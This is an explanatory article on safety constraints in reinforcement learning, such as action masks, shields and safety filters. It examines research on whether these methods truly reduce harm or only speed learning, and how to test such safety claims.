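# Safety Constraints That Also Improve Performance: How to Judge the Safety Claim

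## Methods that reduce harm and speed learning

A dual-benefit method is a technique that reduces some harm from an AI system and also makes the system learn faster or do its task better. Because a single piece of software often produces both effects, a developer who has measured the faster learning can easily claim that the method is also safer without having measured the harm.

Suppose a robot carries boxes across a warehouse whose floor is a grid. At each moment it can move one square in any of four directions or wait. It learns its route by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error against a numerical score. The state is the situation at a given moment (where the robot, the shelves and the people are), and the action is the move the robot picks. After each action the robot receives a number called the reward, for example, plus one for delivering a box and a small deduction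 for every step to discourage delay. An episode is one run from pick-up to delivery. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each state, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

At the start of training, the policy is close to random, so the robot tries everything. Its engineers therefore add an action mask, a filter that sets the probability of disallowed actions to zero before the robot chooses. The mask blocks moves into walls. If the motor controller does not execute such moves and the robot would stay where it is, they are infeasible actions, meaning the robot cannot carry them out in its current state, and blocking them prevents no harm. The mask also blocks moves into squares where a person is standing. These are unsafe actions because the robot can carry them out and would hurt someone.

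Blocking moves into walls and blocking moves into people both speed up learning. The robot wastes a step when it pushes against a wall, and a collision with a person ends the episode before the robot has learned anything about delivering boxes. The two improvements look alike on a chart of reward against training time, but only blocking moves into people prevents injuries. An engineer who masked only the walls could therefore publish a good learning curve without making anyone safer.

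It can be slightly worse than that. Put the robot in a corridor with a wall on either side and a person straight ahead. An untrained policy that spreads its choices evenly over the five actions hits the person one time in five. Mask the two walls, and three actions remain, so the same untrained policy now hits the person one time in three. (The robot also learns sooner, so the total number of collisions over the whole of training could go either way.)

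A real system needs a way to identify dangerous actions. A shield uses a model of the environment to block or replace unsafe actions, and it may work as an action mask. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents a software library that computes, before training, how likely each action in each state is to lead to disaster. The library then gives the learning algorithm a mask that allows only actions below a chosen level of risk. In one of the paper's small grid worlds, the agent must get past lava to reach a goal, crossing tiles on which it sometimes slips sideways. Agents with a shield earned high reward early and seldom fell in. The agent without one also settled at a reasonable reward, which gave little indication that it kept falling into the lava throughout training. In another grid world, an adversary patrols a fixed route and can catch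 the agent. There, the agent without a shield never learned to avoid the adversary reliably, and its low reward reflected this failure.

### The same words for language models

The same vocabulary applies loosely to language models. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Developers then usually train the model on examples of good answers before applying reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the policy is the model itself, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode is one answer or, for an agent that uses tools, one whole task. The reward may come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people would prefer, or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers can work on safety at any of these stages, with examples of refusals, penalties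 for harmful answers, or filters around the finished model. They mostly lack a constraint as precise as the warehouse mask, because nobody can list the harmful sentences in advance the way an engineer can list the occupied squares.

Safety and ability are also harder to separate here. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) points out that training a model towards human preferences may steer it away from hazardous behaviour, but may also make it far more capable, since people prefer intelligent assistants. More capable systems also have fewer random accidents, but can do more damage if used maliciously.

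Differential safety progress is improvement in safety beyond what the accompanying gain in capability would produce on its own. Safetywashing is presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety, deliberately or not. The alignment tax is the performance a system loses when its developers make it safer, and it is negative when performance rises. In the warehouse, presenting the wall mask as a safety feature would be safetywashing, while the mask over people is differential progress with a negative alignment tax.

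### What "safer" can mean

If the engineers say that their mask makes the robot safer, they might mean any of three things. The first is safety in training, where fewer people get hurt while the robot is learning. The second is safety in use, where fewer people get hurt once the robot is at work with the mask still running. The third is that the robot has itself learned to keep away from people, so that its bare policy, the trained policy without its mask or shield, would also avoid harm. The field's definition leaves room for this ambiguity. *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2015) counts a method as safe reinforcement learning if it respects safety constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes", so a method can qualify by respecting them in only one of the two phases.

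One experiment measured all three. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated quadrotor drone to fly a figure of eight within limits on its position, speed and tilt. Their safety filter is a kind of shield that predicts where a proposed action would lead and, if the drone would break a limit, substitutes the nearest action that keeps it within bounds. They trained some policies without the filter and others with it, along with a penalty for each correction and a rule that every episode start from a position the filter could keep safe. They then tested all the policies both with and without the filter. The figures below compare the plainest version of training without the filter with the version of filtered training that scored best. The return is the total reward for one flight, with a maximum of 250.

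| | Training without the filter | Training with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps that broke a limit | 82.8% | 0.22% |
| Violations in test flights, filter on | none | none |
| Violations in test flights, filter off | yes | yes |
| Average return, filter on | 200.2 | 214.1 |
| Average return, filter off | 222.1 | 31.2 |

Training with the filter is far safer than training without it, but both policies are equally safe in use if the filter stays on, because it catches violations however the policy was trained. Without the filter, all the policies broke the limits. The policy trained with the filter could barely fly without it, whereas the other performed better once the filter was removed, probably because the figure of eight it was rewarded for following ran slightly outside the permitted space. Making the correction penalty ten times heavier brought the average return without the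 filter back up to 210.7. Heavier penalties also reduced violations but never eliminated them.

The filter also helped with learning. With filtered actions and safe starting positions, the drone reached 80% of its final return in about a tenth of the training steps that ordinary training needed, though with all the changes in place each step took about five times as long to compute. But the near-zero violation rate depends on the set-up. In the noisier simulation that the team used to prepare policies for a real drone, the simulated drone still broke limits in 2.7% to 11.9% of steps during training with the filter, depending on the penalty, compared with 47.7% without the filter or penalty.

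Other experiments also give little reason to trust a policy once its shield is removed. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a version of the game Snake against an opponent. With the shield on during play, they all did about equally well and never lost through a collision. With the shield off, the agent trained without one beat every agent trained with one. Some of the shielded agents had lost 100 points for every blocked move, but they still didn't learn the danger as well as the agent that had crashed during training. This is probably because an agent that never crashes has very little experience of the consequences to learn from.

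*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes the same over-reliance in agents whose shield is suddenly removed. It proposes applying the shield with a probability that falls over time, so that the agent encounters the bad outcomes the shield used to prevent. This allows some harm during training in the hope of a policy that performs better without the shield, so it is sensible only where that harm is tolerable. The proposal is for shields that are stricter than safety requires.

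This matters little in a warehouse where the mask never fails and is never removed, but it matters a lot if a sensor can miss a person or if another company might copy the policy and run it without the mask.

*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) describes applying a shield either during training or to a policy that has already been trained. Only a shield used during training makes collecting experience more efficient. Adding one afterward may make the robot safer in use, but the robot will not have learned any faster. Even during training, the gain depends on the shield being accurate, since a faulty one can block good actions as well as bad ones.

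### An old pairing

Researchers have claimed for decades that safety methods can both reduce harm and speed learning. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods with hard guarantees, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) trace the discussion of risk in reinforcement learning back to the 1990s. They report that safety was introduced because it focused learning on relevant or safe regions and helped the policy converge, or settle, sooner. Demand for formal guarantees grew later, when learned controllers began to look practical outside the laboratory.

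*Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning* (Singh, Barto and colleagues, 1993) gives an early example of a constraint that made learning safer and faster. A simulated robot learned only in what proportion to mix two ready-made controllers, one that steers away from obstacles and one that skirts along them. After 100 trials it performed as well as a robot that chose its own accelerations did after more than 20,000, and the unrestricted robot crashed into the walls over 200 times. But the unrestricted robot's final solution was 6% better, so anyone claiming that a method "improves performance" needs to say at what point in training.

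Nine years later, Perkins and Barto (2002) made a similar case in *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent switched among controllers designed so that any order of switching would be safe, and they listed "accelerated learning" among the practical benefits. Safety and faster learning often come together because random exploration hinders both. García and Fernández explain that it wastes much of the agent's time in irrelevant regions and can lead the agent into states where it damages itself or something else. Knowledge that steers the agent away from bad regions may therefore help with both problems, whatever its designer intended. Their survey even includes methods that weren't built for safety, such as the winning entry in a 2009 helicopter-control competition. Its designers started from copies of policies that already flew without error, which led to quick convergence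 and, indirectly, fewer crashes.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with a suitable filter, an agent trained under hard safety constraints can still reach the best policy those constraints allow. This counters the common and long-standing view that such constraints interfere with learning and limit how good the final policy can get. The proof does not establish that filtering speeds up learning, so a developer who claims a gain in speed still has to measure it.

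### How two papers word the claim

*Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reviews earlier work on robots, cars and traffic signals and concludes that masking "consistently accelerates learning, enforces safety, and improves policy robustness". Some of the reviewed work supports all three claims. One lane-changing system predicted every position that the surrounding cars could reach and masked lane changes into those areas. On recorded motorway traffic, it avoided all collisions and learned faster than an agent without the mask. But the conclusion also covers a mask whose purpose is to spare drivers the annoyance of erratic traffic lights.

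Their own mask limits a simulated car's steering to changes of at most two notches from its present setting, to remove steering that they class as physically infeasible. In the terms of the warehouse example, it is mostly a wall mask. It did not speed up learning either: the car needed about 2.75 million training steps to reach the target reward, against 1.88 million with the full set of actions. (Another of their schemes, in which each action adjusts the current steering, needed about 1.02 million.) The tests recorded how often the car reached its goal, its reward, the length of its episodes and how far it strayed from the middle of the lane, but the paper gives no collision rate. The success rate doesn't show how often the car crashed, because driving too slowly or drifting too far off course also ends an episode in failure. Some of the blocked steering may have been possible and dangerous,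 but nobody can tell without a count of collisions.

Theile, Dirnberger and colleagues (2024), in *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints*, are much more careful. Their method first trains one network to generate actions that satisfy the constraints, then trains a policy to choose among those actions. They write that their focus "is not on ensuring guaranteed constraint satisfaction". They aim to use prior knowledge, even if imperfect, to make training faster and its results better. They could have presented this as a safety method, since one of their test tasks is a robot arm among obstacles and they report better constraint satisfaction than other safe-learning methods achieve. Their term "feasible" is easy to misread, because it covers safety constraints too. A feasible action breaks no constraint now and leaves some way of breaking none later,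 so driving the warehouse robot into a person would count as infeasible.

### The questions to ask

To judge a claim of this kind, a reader should first establish which harm the developer claims to reduce, and whether the claim covers training, use with the constraint on, or the policy acting without the constraint. The next question is what caused the gain. If the warehouse robot now hits fewer people, the mask over people may be responsible, or the robot may have become better at its job and so spend less time on the floor. The reader should also check what the safety score measures, since a more capable system may score higher on a safety test without any work on safety.

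The next step is to ask how use will change. Warehouses will buy more of a robot that learns in a day and has a good record, and every extra shift increases its exposure, the number of occasions on which it could cause harm. The last step is to check what the developer reported, especially whether anyone counted the collisions or only the deliveries.

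## How action masks speed learning, and what they guarantee

An action mask limits which actions an agent can take and also changes what the agent learns from the actions it does take. The second effect is less visible, and it explains much of what goes wrong when someone later removes the mask. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example of both effects that is small enough to work through by hand.

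An agent's network gives each of its four actions a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each logit by the sum of all four exponentials. If every logit is 1.0, each action has a probability of 0.25. The agent picks the first action, receives a reward of 1, and the episode ends.

A policy gradient algorithm then adjusts the logits so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. With softmax, the adjustment is 1 − p for the action the agent took and −p for every other action, where p is that action's probability. The algorithm multiplies each adjustment by the total reward that followed, which is 1 here. The list of adjustments, called the gradient, is therefore [0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25], which makes the first action more likely and the other three less likely.

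Suppose a mask forbids the third action. In practice, the mask replaces that action's logit with a negative number so large, such as −100 million, that its exponential is practically zero. The other three actions now each have a probability of 0.33. If the agent picks the first action again, the gradient is [0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33].

Huang and Ontañón show that an algorithm can learn from this masked gradient if the mask is counted as part of the policy. The policy gradient theorem guarantees that such adjustments raise the expected reward on average, but only if the agent acted on the probabilities in the formula and those probabilities vary smoothly with the network's parameters. Counting the mask as part of the policy meets the first condition, because the formula then uses the masked probabilities the agent acted on. The second also holds, because in any given state the mask either passes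 a logit through unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. The proof covers only the masked policy, not how the policy would behave without the mask.

The zero in the gradient comes from the constant. However the network changes the third logit, the mask outputs minus 100 million, so the algorithm finds nothing to gain or lose by changing it. The agent gets no direct lesson about the forbidden action. Apply the masked adjustment once, at full size, and the logits become 1.67, 0.67, 1.0 and 0.67. Take the mask off, and the forbidden action has a probability of about 23%, against 16% for each of the two permitted actions that the agent passed over. (A real network uses the same parameters in every state, so the forbidden action's logit will also drift for unrelated reasons, up or down.)

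### Four maps in a strategy game

Huang and Ontañón tested masks in µRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. The agent has a base and a worker. It earns a point each time the worker picks up a resource and another each time the worker brings it home. A game lasts at most 200 steps. To give an order, the agent must choose the square of the unit that will carry it out, and usually only two squares on the map hold a unit it can command. An agent choosing squares at random picks one of these with probability 2/16 (0.125) on the smallest map and 2/576 (about 0.003) on the largest.

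Some agents trained with a mask that kept them from choosing squares without a usable unit. Others had no mask and lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for every invalid order. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps, and the figures below are averages over four random seeds.

| Map size | 4×4 | 10×10 | 16×16 | 24×24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of picking a usable unit at random | 0.125 | 0.02 | 0.0078 | 0.0034 |
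| Return with the mask | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Return with the best of the four penalties | 40.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Return after training with the mask and removing it | 33.5 | 25.9 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

On the smallest map, a well-chosen penalty eventually did as well as the mask. On the others, penalties failed almost completely because the agents rarely found a reward to learn from. With the mask, an agent found its first reward within about 400 steps on every map. On the 10×10 map, agents without the mask needed between about 8,000 and 17,000 steps, depending on the penalty.

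On that map, the agents with the harshest penalty, a full point for each invalid order, had stopped giving invalid orders by the end of training, but they also earned no reward. A developer who counted only invalid orders would have given these agents a perfect score even though they earned nothing.

Huang and Ontañón stress that agents keep some useful behaviour without the mask, and the 17 points in the last row of the table are far better than the 1 point that penalties achieved on the same maps. But on the 16×16 map, these agents also sent about 165 orders per game to squares with no usable unit. In this game, such an order only wastes a step. If the mask had been blocking moves into people, 17 points would not make up for 165 attempts per game.

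In another variant, the agent chose its actions with the mask on but learned from the unmasked gradient, which does lower the forbidden action's logit. It earned about as much as with ordinary masking, or more, and on the smallest map the worker learned to cross to the far side for extra resources. But the policy changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map training took 49% of the available steps to reach the target return, against 18% for ordinary masking. Unfortunately, these agents were not tested with the mask removed, although they were the ones trained directly to avoid forbidden actions.

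The experiment is good evidence that masks speed up learning when usable actions are rare. The mask helped even though it covered only the choice of unit and attack target, so the agent could still get the other details of an order wrong. The experiment provides no evidence about safety, because none of the blocked orders could hurt anything.

### How a lesson spreads to the wrong states

Agents without masks learn slowly partly because they waste steps. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) identifies another reason. An action such as descending a staircase may be useless nearly everywhere but essential in one place. An agent that hasn't found the staircase keeps trying to descend in corridors, and training keeps making the action less likely there. Because the network shares its parameters across states,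 the action also becomes less likely on the staircase, before the agent ever reaches it.

A theorem bounds this effect. If n actions start out equally likely, the probability that the agent takes the essential action when it first reaches the right place is at most exp(−K)/n, where K is the total suppression from all training steps so far. Each step adds more to K if the agent tries the action often, if the action does badly, and if the network represents the corridor and the staircase in similar ways. The theorem requires that the invalid action always be worse than some valid one and that the representations overlap. It also assumes that the representation stays fixed while the agent learns, which isn't true of a deep network.

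The measurements still fit the theory. In Craftax, a crafting and dungeon game with 43 actions, the probability of descending at a staircase started at 1/43 (about 0.023). Without a mask, it fell below 0.0001 within 50 million frames and stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million frames. With a mask, it stayed at roughly 0.5 or higher.

Yet the agents without a mask mostly recovered. The largest network reached a final return of 43.9 without a mask and 45.6 with one, and in a simpler version of the game the unmasked agent finished slightly ahead, at 19.2 against 18.9. So in these games the mask mainly saves time, whereas in the strategy game the agent needed it to learn the task within the training budget.

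The same spreading of lessons could help safety. A robot that has hit someone in one aisle may become more cautious in aisles it has never visited. A mask prevents the robot from learning that caution too. Zabounidis and colleagues found that after masked training, the network's internal activity in states where an action was valid correlated at about 0.8 or more with its activity in states where the action was invalid. The network had hardly learned to tell the two kinds of state apart, because the mask had always blocked the invalid actions.

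In tests without the true masks, these agents' return in Craftax fell from 45.6 to −0.9. This result isn't quite comparable to the decline in the strategy game, which was partial and looks far milder. The paper describes the Craftax agents in one place as running without masks and in another as running with predicted ones, though nobody had trained a predictor for them. Part of the drop may therefore come from a bad mask and not from the policy without a mask.

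### Deciding which actions are safe

To reduce harm, engineers need a mask based on a judgement about which actions are dangerous. Krasowski and colleagues define this judgement as a safety function, φ(s, a), which equals 1 if action a is verified safe in state s and 0 otherwise. The provably safe action set for a state contains every action for which the function equals 1.

The safety function may reject a safe action that it can't verify as safe, but it must never accept an unsafe one. For example, a warehouse robot's safety function might block a square that a person is about to leave, which would delay the robot but hurt nobody.

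Verification has to cover more than the next moment. An action passes only if every state it could lead to is safe and offers at least one verified action, and so on until the episode ends. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and once the valve is opened or closed, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. At 95 litres, opening the valve breaks no rule in the first second. But if no water flowed out, three seconds at 2 litres per second would bring the tank to 101 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

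Alshiekh and colleagues write the safety requirements in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "in the next step", and add a coarse model of how the tank can behave. An algorithm derives the number 93 from these by treating the problem as a game. The environment makes any move that the model permits, the controller replies, and the controller loses if it ever breaks a requirement. The algorithm finds every position from which the controller can avoid ever losing, and the shield allows exactly those actions that lead to such positions whatever the environment does. The tank game has 602 positions.

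A shield built in this way provably interferes as little as possible, given the model. It blocks an action only if that action could lead to a violation in some environment consistent with the model. A vaguer model is consistent with more environments, so the shield has to block more actions.

### Masking, replacing and projecting

Once the safety function exists, engineers can apply it in three ways. Masking removes the unverified actions before the agent chooses. Replacement and projection let the agent choose freely and change the action only if it fails the check. Replacement substitutes a verified action that is either random or supplied by a fail-safe controller. Projection substitutes the verified action closest to the agent's choice, as the filter on the simulated drone did in Pizarro Bejarano's experiment.

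Masking, replacement and projection differ in what the engineers must compute. Masking requires them to determine whether each action is safe in every state the agent visits, which is easy for five moves on a grid but hard for a steering angle that can take any value. Replacement can work with a single safe action, such as braking. Projection requires solving an optimisation problem at each step. Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave this problem without a solution, so projection also needs a fallback.

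Their benchmark compares masking, replacement and projection on a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane and has to hover at a fixed point in gusty air. They also ran a simpler test with a pendulum. They used five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. Agents using any of the three methods never broke the safety limits, whereas ordinary agents broke them during training and still did so occasionally after their performance had levelled off.

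Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed the fewest interventions. A fixed penalty for each intervention improved both replacement and projection, and both then outperformed the average ordinary agent. Masking did less well on the quadrotor, but this is weak evidence about masks in general. No method existed for masking continuous actions, so Krasowski and colleagues devised a simple one that shrinks the whole range of actions to fit inside a box of safe ones, which can leave out many other safe actions. For discrete actions, they report that masking is easy to implement and performs well.

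The safe agents also started with higher rewards and then learned about as fast as the ordinary ones, or faster. Krasowski and colleagues attribute the faster learning partly to the smaller set of actions to choose from. They add that ordinary agents may sometimes learn more about how the system behaves, because they also see what unsafe actions do.

With replacement and projection, the trained policy may keep proposing unsafe actions indefinitely. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to score a proposal that the shield overrules. If the agent receives the reward earned by the substitute action, it has no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe one, which may even be part of its best policy. If it receives a punishment, it will tend to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, but it is not guaranteed to stop making them all. They conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

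### What the guarantee rests on

The guarantee is that if the system starts in a provably safe state, some sequence of provably safe actions will keep it safe until the end of the episode. The proof is a simple induction, because each verified action leads only to states where another verified action is available, so the difficulty is all in meeting the conditions.

The safety specification has to be right. If it covers people but omits forklifts, the mask will let the robot drive into a forklift without violating it. Even careful specifications often guarantee less than an outsider would expect. Krasowski and colleagues note that engineers commonly settle for "legal" or "passive" safety, which doesn't count collisions that somebody else made unavoidable, so a car proven safe in this sense can still be in a crash.

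The model must also cover everything the real system might do, including disturbances and the modeller's own errors. It can be crude as long as it errs on the side of allowing too much. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller wins the game if the environment ever does something the model rules out. This is mathematically reasonable, since no controller can be safe in every conceivable environment. But if the water supply delivers 3 litres per second, which the model rules out, the shield's guarantee no longer holds. Krasowski and colleagues describe a method that partly addresses this by comparing recent events with the model while the system runs, which reveals that the guarantee has lapsed.

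The quadrotor benchmark recorded zero violations, but it didn't test this condition, because the simulated gusts stayed within the bounds for which the safety function had been computed. The result confirms that the mathematics and the code work. Only measurements on real hardware could show how often a real quadrotor would meet something outside those bounds.

A safe start matters because in some states no action is safe. If a person steps out from behind a shelf half a metre in front of a moving robot, braking may already be too late, and the mask must either allow an unsafe action or block every action. The system also has to know which state it is in. Krasowski and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if the sensors are accurate within known limits, so the perception system must be verified separately. For a robot that recognises people with a camera and a neural network,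 this may well be the hardest condition to meet.

### When a constraint gets in the way

The simplest way a constraint can hurt performance is by blocking too many actions. If the safety function can verify only a few actions as safe in each state, the agent has little to explore and may never find a good policy. Krasowski and colleagues give the example of a car that stays at the side of the road forever, which is safe but useless. Even with a perfect safety function, safety and performance still conflict in some cases. For example, a car that drives faster arrives sooner but has more trouble avoiding collisions.

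A constraint may also make no difference to learning. Alshiekh and colleagues found that shields helped in most of their tests. Shielded agents reached the best policy much sooner in the water tank, and a simulated car with a shield learned faster and never crashed. In the submarine game Seaquest, the shield prevented violations of two rules about surfacing but left the learning curve unchanged. In one grid world, some shielded agents settled on a longer route than necessary.

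Projection has its own problem, which *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) calls action aliasing. Suppose a car may safely steer by up to 10 degrees. If the policy proposes 11 degrees or 40, the filter changes it to 10. The car moves the same way and earns the same reward in both cases, so the agent gets no indication that 11 was nearly right and 40 was far off.

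The filter's effect on learning depends on where the engineers place it. They can treat it as part of the environment, so that the agent has to learn its effects through experience. Many algorithms use a second network, the critic, to estimate how much reward an action will bring. Outside the safe set, the critic's estimate becomes flat in the direction of the correction, so the policy has no slope to follow back towards safety. The engineers can instead build the filter into the policy and differentiate through it. The critic then receives only safe actions, but the derivative of the projection is zero in the direction of the correction, so the policy still has no slope to follow.

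Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have equally good optimal policies, assuming that the safe set is convex (it has no dents or holes). For some algorithms, such as A2C, training is identical in both. For TD3, whose policy always picks the same action in a given state, the filter's placement matters. In four simulated tasks, with seven training runs each, some runs failed to converge when the filter was part of the policy, most severely in the more complex tasks. Filters in the environment caused less trouble, perhaps because real critics are inaccurate and can leave a slope where an accurate critic would be flat.

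In a small demonstration with an accurate critic, the policy settled on an unsafe action outside the permitted set. The filter would have corrected it, but not to the best safe action.

A penalty proportional to the squared size of the correction usually helps, because a 40-degree correction is then penalized more than an 11-degree one. But in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles, every remedy tested slightly reduced A2C's performance. A penalty changes the goal of training, and an agent that avoids triggering the filter may stay further from the obstacles than it needs to.

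### The proof that filtering need not cost performance

These difficulties seem to conflict with *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, which proves that a good enough filter doesn't lower the performance an agent can eventually reach. The proof concerns an ideal filter, which changes any action that could take the system out of its safe set and leaves every other action alone. The safe set is the largest set of states within which some controller can keep the system safe forever.

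The best return an agent can achieve with the filter equals the best return of any safe policy. Every safe policy passes through the filter unchanged, so an agent trained behind it can still find the best one. Everything the agent does behind the filter is safe, so it can't score higher than that policy. The filter also counts as a fixed part of the environment, so an algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this type will also converge with the filter.

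An agent free to break the rules may still do better. The proof also assumes that every episode starts inside the safe set, that the environment doesn't change over time, that rewards are bounded, and that the same filter stays on after training.

This is consistent with Markgraf and colleagues, who also find that the best achievable result is unaffected. The failures they report concern whether a practical algorithm reaches that result. The proof guarantees convergence only for algorithms that already have a convergence guarantee, and deep networks with a limited training budget generally don't. The proof also doesn't cover training with a penalty for interventions, the usual remedy for aliasing, because the penalty changes the reward.

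The ideal filter is rarely available. According to the paper, the standard exact method for computing one becomes impractical beyond about six continuous state variables, and the simulated car in its experiments has more than 40 sensor readings. The experiments therefore used learned approximations, with five random seeds. One filter simulated taking the proposed action and then switching to a fallback controller, and it allowed the action only if the car could still stop safely. This filter allowed no violations. Another used a network's estimate of whether the car was in danger, and it allowed some violations, though fewer than occurred without a filter.

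The first result depends on the car being safe once it has stopped. The filter needs a safe state of this kind that it can check. An aeroplane in flight can't stop, so its engineers would have to find a different safe state.

In both tasks, the filtered agents ended with returns at least as high as those of the unfiltered ones. The simulating filter made learning much faster when the car had to drive fast around a circle close to the walls, but it had little effect on learning speed when the car had to reach a goal past some pillars. The paper's explanation is that pursuing reward in the circle task leads straight into the walls, so the filter removes many useless attempts, whereas the way to the goal is often clear. If this is right, a safety filter speeds up learning more when the agent's exploration would otherwise lead it into danger more often, and a speed-up measured in one task may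 not carry over to another.

### Masks that an agent has to learn

In the examples so far, engineers supplied the mask. In many settings they can't, because nobody can write down the rules or because the system has only camera images as input and can't determine from them which rule applies. Researchers have recently tried learning the mask instead.

Zabounidis and colleagues train with true masks while also teaching the network to predict which actions the mask allows. After training, the predictions replace the mask. In Craftax, this raised the return without true masks from −0.9 to 43.2, close to the 43.9 of an agent that had never used a mask. Learning to predict the mask also raised the return with true masks still on, from 45.6 to 48.8. The method needs correct labels throughout training, which a simulator can provide but a real warehouse probably can't.

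The predictor was about 99% accurate, which is plenty for avoiding wasted moves. But it evaluates 43 actions in every state, so a 1% error rate would mean at least one mistake in about a third of all states if its errors were independent. They probably aren't, and many would only block a harmless action. The training method also gives more weight to errors that would change the agent's behaviour more. That makes sense for performance, but for safety, an error should weigh more if the action would do more harm, even if the agent would seldom choose it.

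In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) give an agent known rules and train it to recognise when they apply. In one task, the agent sees a Sudoku grid as a picture of handwritten digits. It has the rules of Sudoku in logical form but must learn to read the picture, and its only feedback about the rules is whether a move broke one. Because of the logical structure, training on a single bad move lowered the probability of four related moves, whereas a standard method that penalises violations lowered only the probability of the move it had seen.

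On ordinary 5×5 Sudoku, 4.3% of training episodes with the learned mask contained a violation, compared with 100% for PPO, a standard algorithm without a mask. The final reward was also higher, at 2.7 compared with −5.2. Results were similar for placing queens on a chessboard and colouring graphs. But violations were more common early in training, when the mask was less well trained, so the method offers no hard guarantee. Han and colleagues also use "infeasible" for unsafe and unethical actions, but all their tests are puzzles in which forbidden moves cause no harm.

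Early mistakes are hard to avoid if the agent must learn by experience what is forbidden. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy, 2026) models this problem with episodes that end when the agent takes an invalid action. Every attempted action also reveals an exact score showing how far it was from the line between valid and invalid. If d independent features determine validity, a sensible learner makes at most d mistakes, because it learns something new from each one. No learner can do much better in the worst case, since in some environments any algorithm loses at least (H/4) × min(T, d − 1) in total reward over T episodes of H steps each.

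Both assumptions are generous. The score contains no noise and depends linearly on the features. A real robot has to notice a near miss to learn from it, and it may have to repeat a mistake several times before the cause is clear.

The better algorithm plans its exploration so that mistakes lose less reward. In one example, the agent can test doubtful actions at the start of an episode, where an error loses all the reward that would have followed, or at the end, where it loses almost none. Waiting until the end is clearly right if a mistake only wastes time, as in the paper's example of an engineering design that fails a simulated test. But a collision with a person does the same damage whenever it happens in the episode, so an agent that loses less reward may still hit just as many people.

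## Separating the two benefits by experiment

If a warehouse robot with a mask learns faster and hits fewer people than one without, a developer can find out why in five steps:

1. Before training anything, decide what counts as harm and how to count it.
2. Run the on-off test: train the robot with and without the mask, then test each version with and without it.
3. Train further robots as controls, for example with masks that contain no information about danger.
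4. Compare the harm done by robots that have trained equally long, and again by robots that deliver boxes equally well.
5. Repeat the training several times from different random seeds.

None of the studies below did all five, though the drone study came close.

### Counting the harm

Reward is a poor measure of harm because it also depends on performance. In the two-player Snake game of *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent can lose by crashing or because its opponent finishes eating its apples first. An agent that learns to eat faster will lose less often even if it crashes just as much. The right measure of harm here is the number of games lost to collisions. The paper plots this number, but its table of final results gives only scores and wins.

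The developer also has to decide what to divide the harm by. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* includes a maze of traps in which an episode ends at the first crash. An untrained agent moving at random lasts about 12 steps. If it later learned to last 40 steps and then crash, its crashes per episode would stay the same, while its crashes per step would fall by more than two thirds. In the warehouse, a company that needs a fixed number of boxes moved should look at collisions per delivery, but someone who works an eight-hour shift in the aisles will care more about collisions per hour.

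The choice between counting training steps and counting games also affects claims about learning speed. The Snake researchers plotted learning against training steps because a shield prevents early losses, which makes games last longer at first. Plotting it against games would have made the shielded agents look better because they got more experience per game.

### The on-off test in Snake

The Snake experiment includes a full on-off test of an agent whose reward encourages recklessness. The agent gets 100 points for winning, including by cutting off the other snake, and 10 for each apple. It loses 100 for a defeat and 50 for a tie. After training, each version played 1,000 games with the shield off and 1,000 with it on. In these tests, the shield blocked any move with more than a 1% risk of collision over the next 15 steps. If every move was riskier than that, it allowed only the safest.

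Two versions trained with what the paper calls an informed shield, which blocked risky moves and deducted 100 points for each one. The strict shield blocked moves with a risk above 1%, while the lenient one blocked only moves with a risk above 50%.

| Training | Score, shield off | Score, shield on | Gain from switching it on | Wins, shield off | Wins, shield on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 78.13 | 95.97 | 17.84 | 870 | 913 |
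| Strict shield | 39.06 | 93.26 | 54.20 | 698 | 906 |
| Strict informed shield | 60.28 | 97.50 | 37.22 | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient informed shield | 45.05 | 96.89 | 51.84 | 741 | 925 |

The first two rows are the basic on-off test. Turning the shield on during use adds 17.84 points for the agent trained without it and 54.20 for the agent trained with it. Training with the shield lowers the score by 39.07 points if the shield is off during use (from 78.13 to 39.06) and by 2.71 points if it is on (from 95.97 to 93.26).

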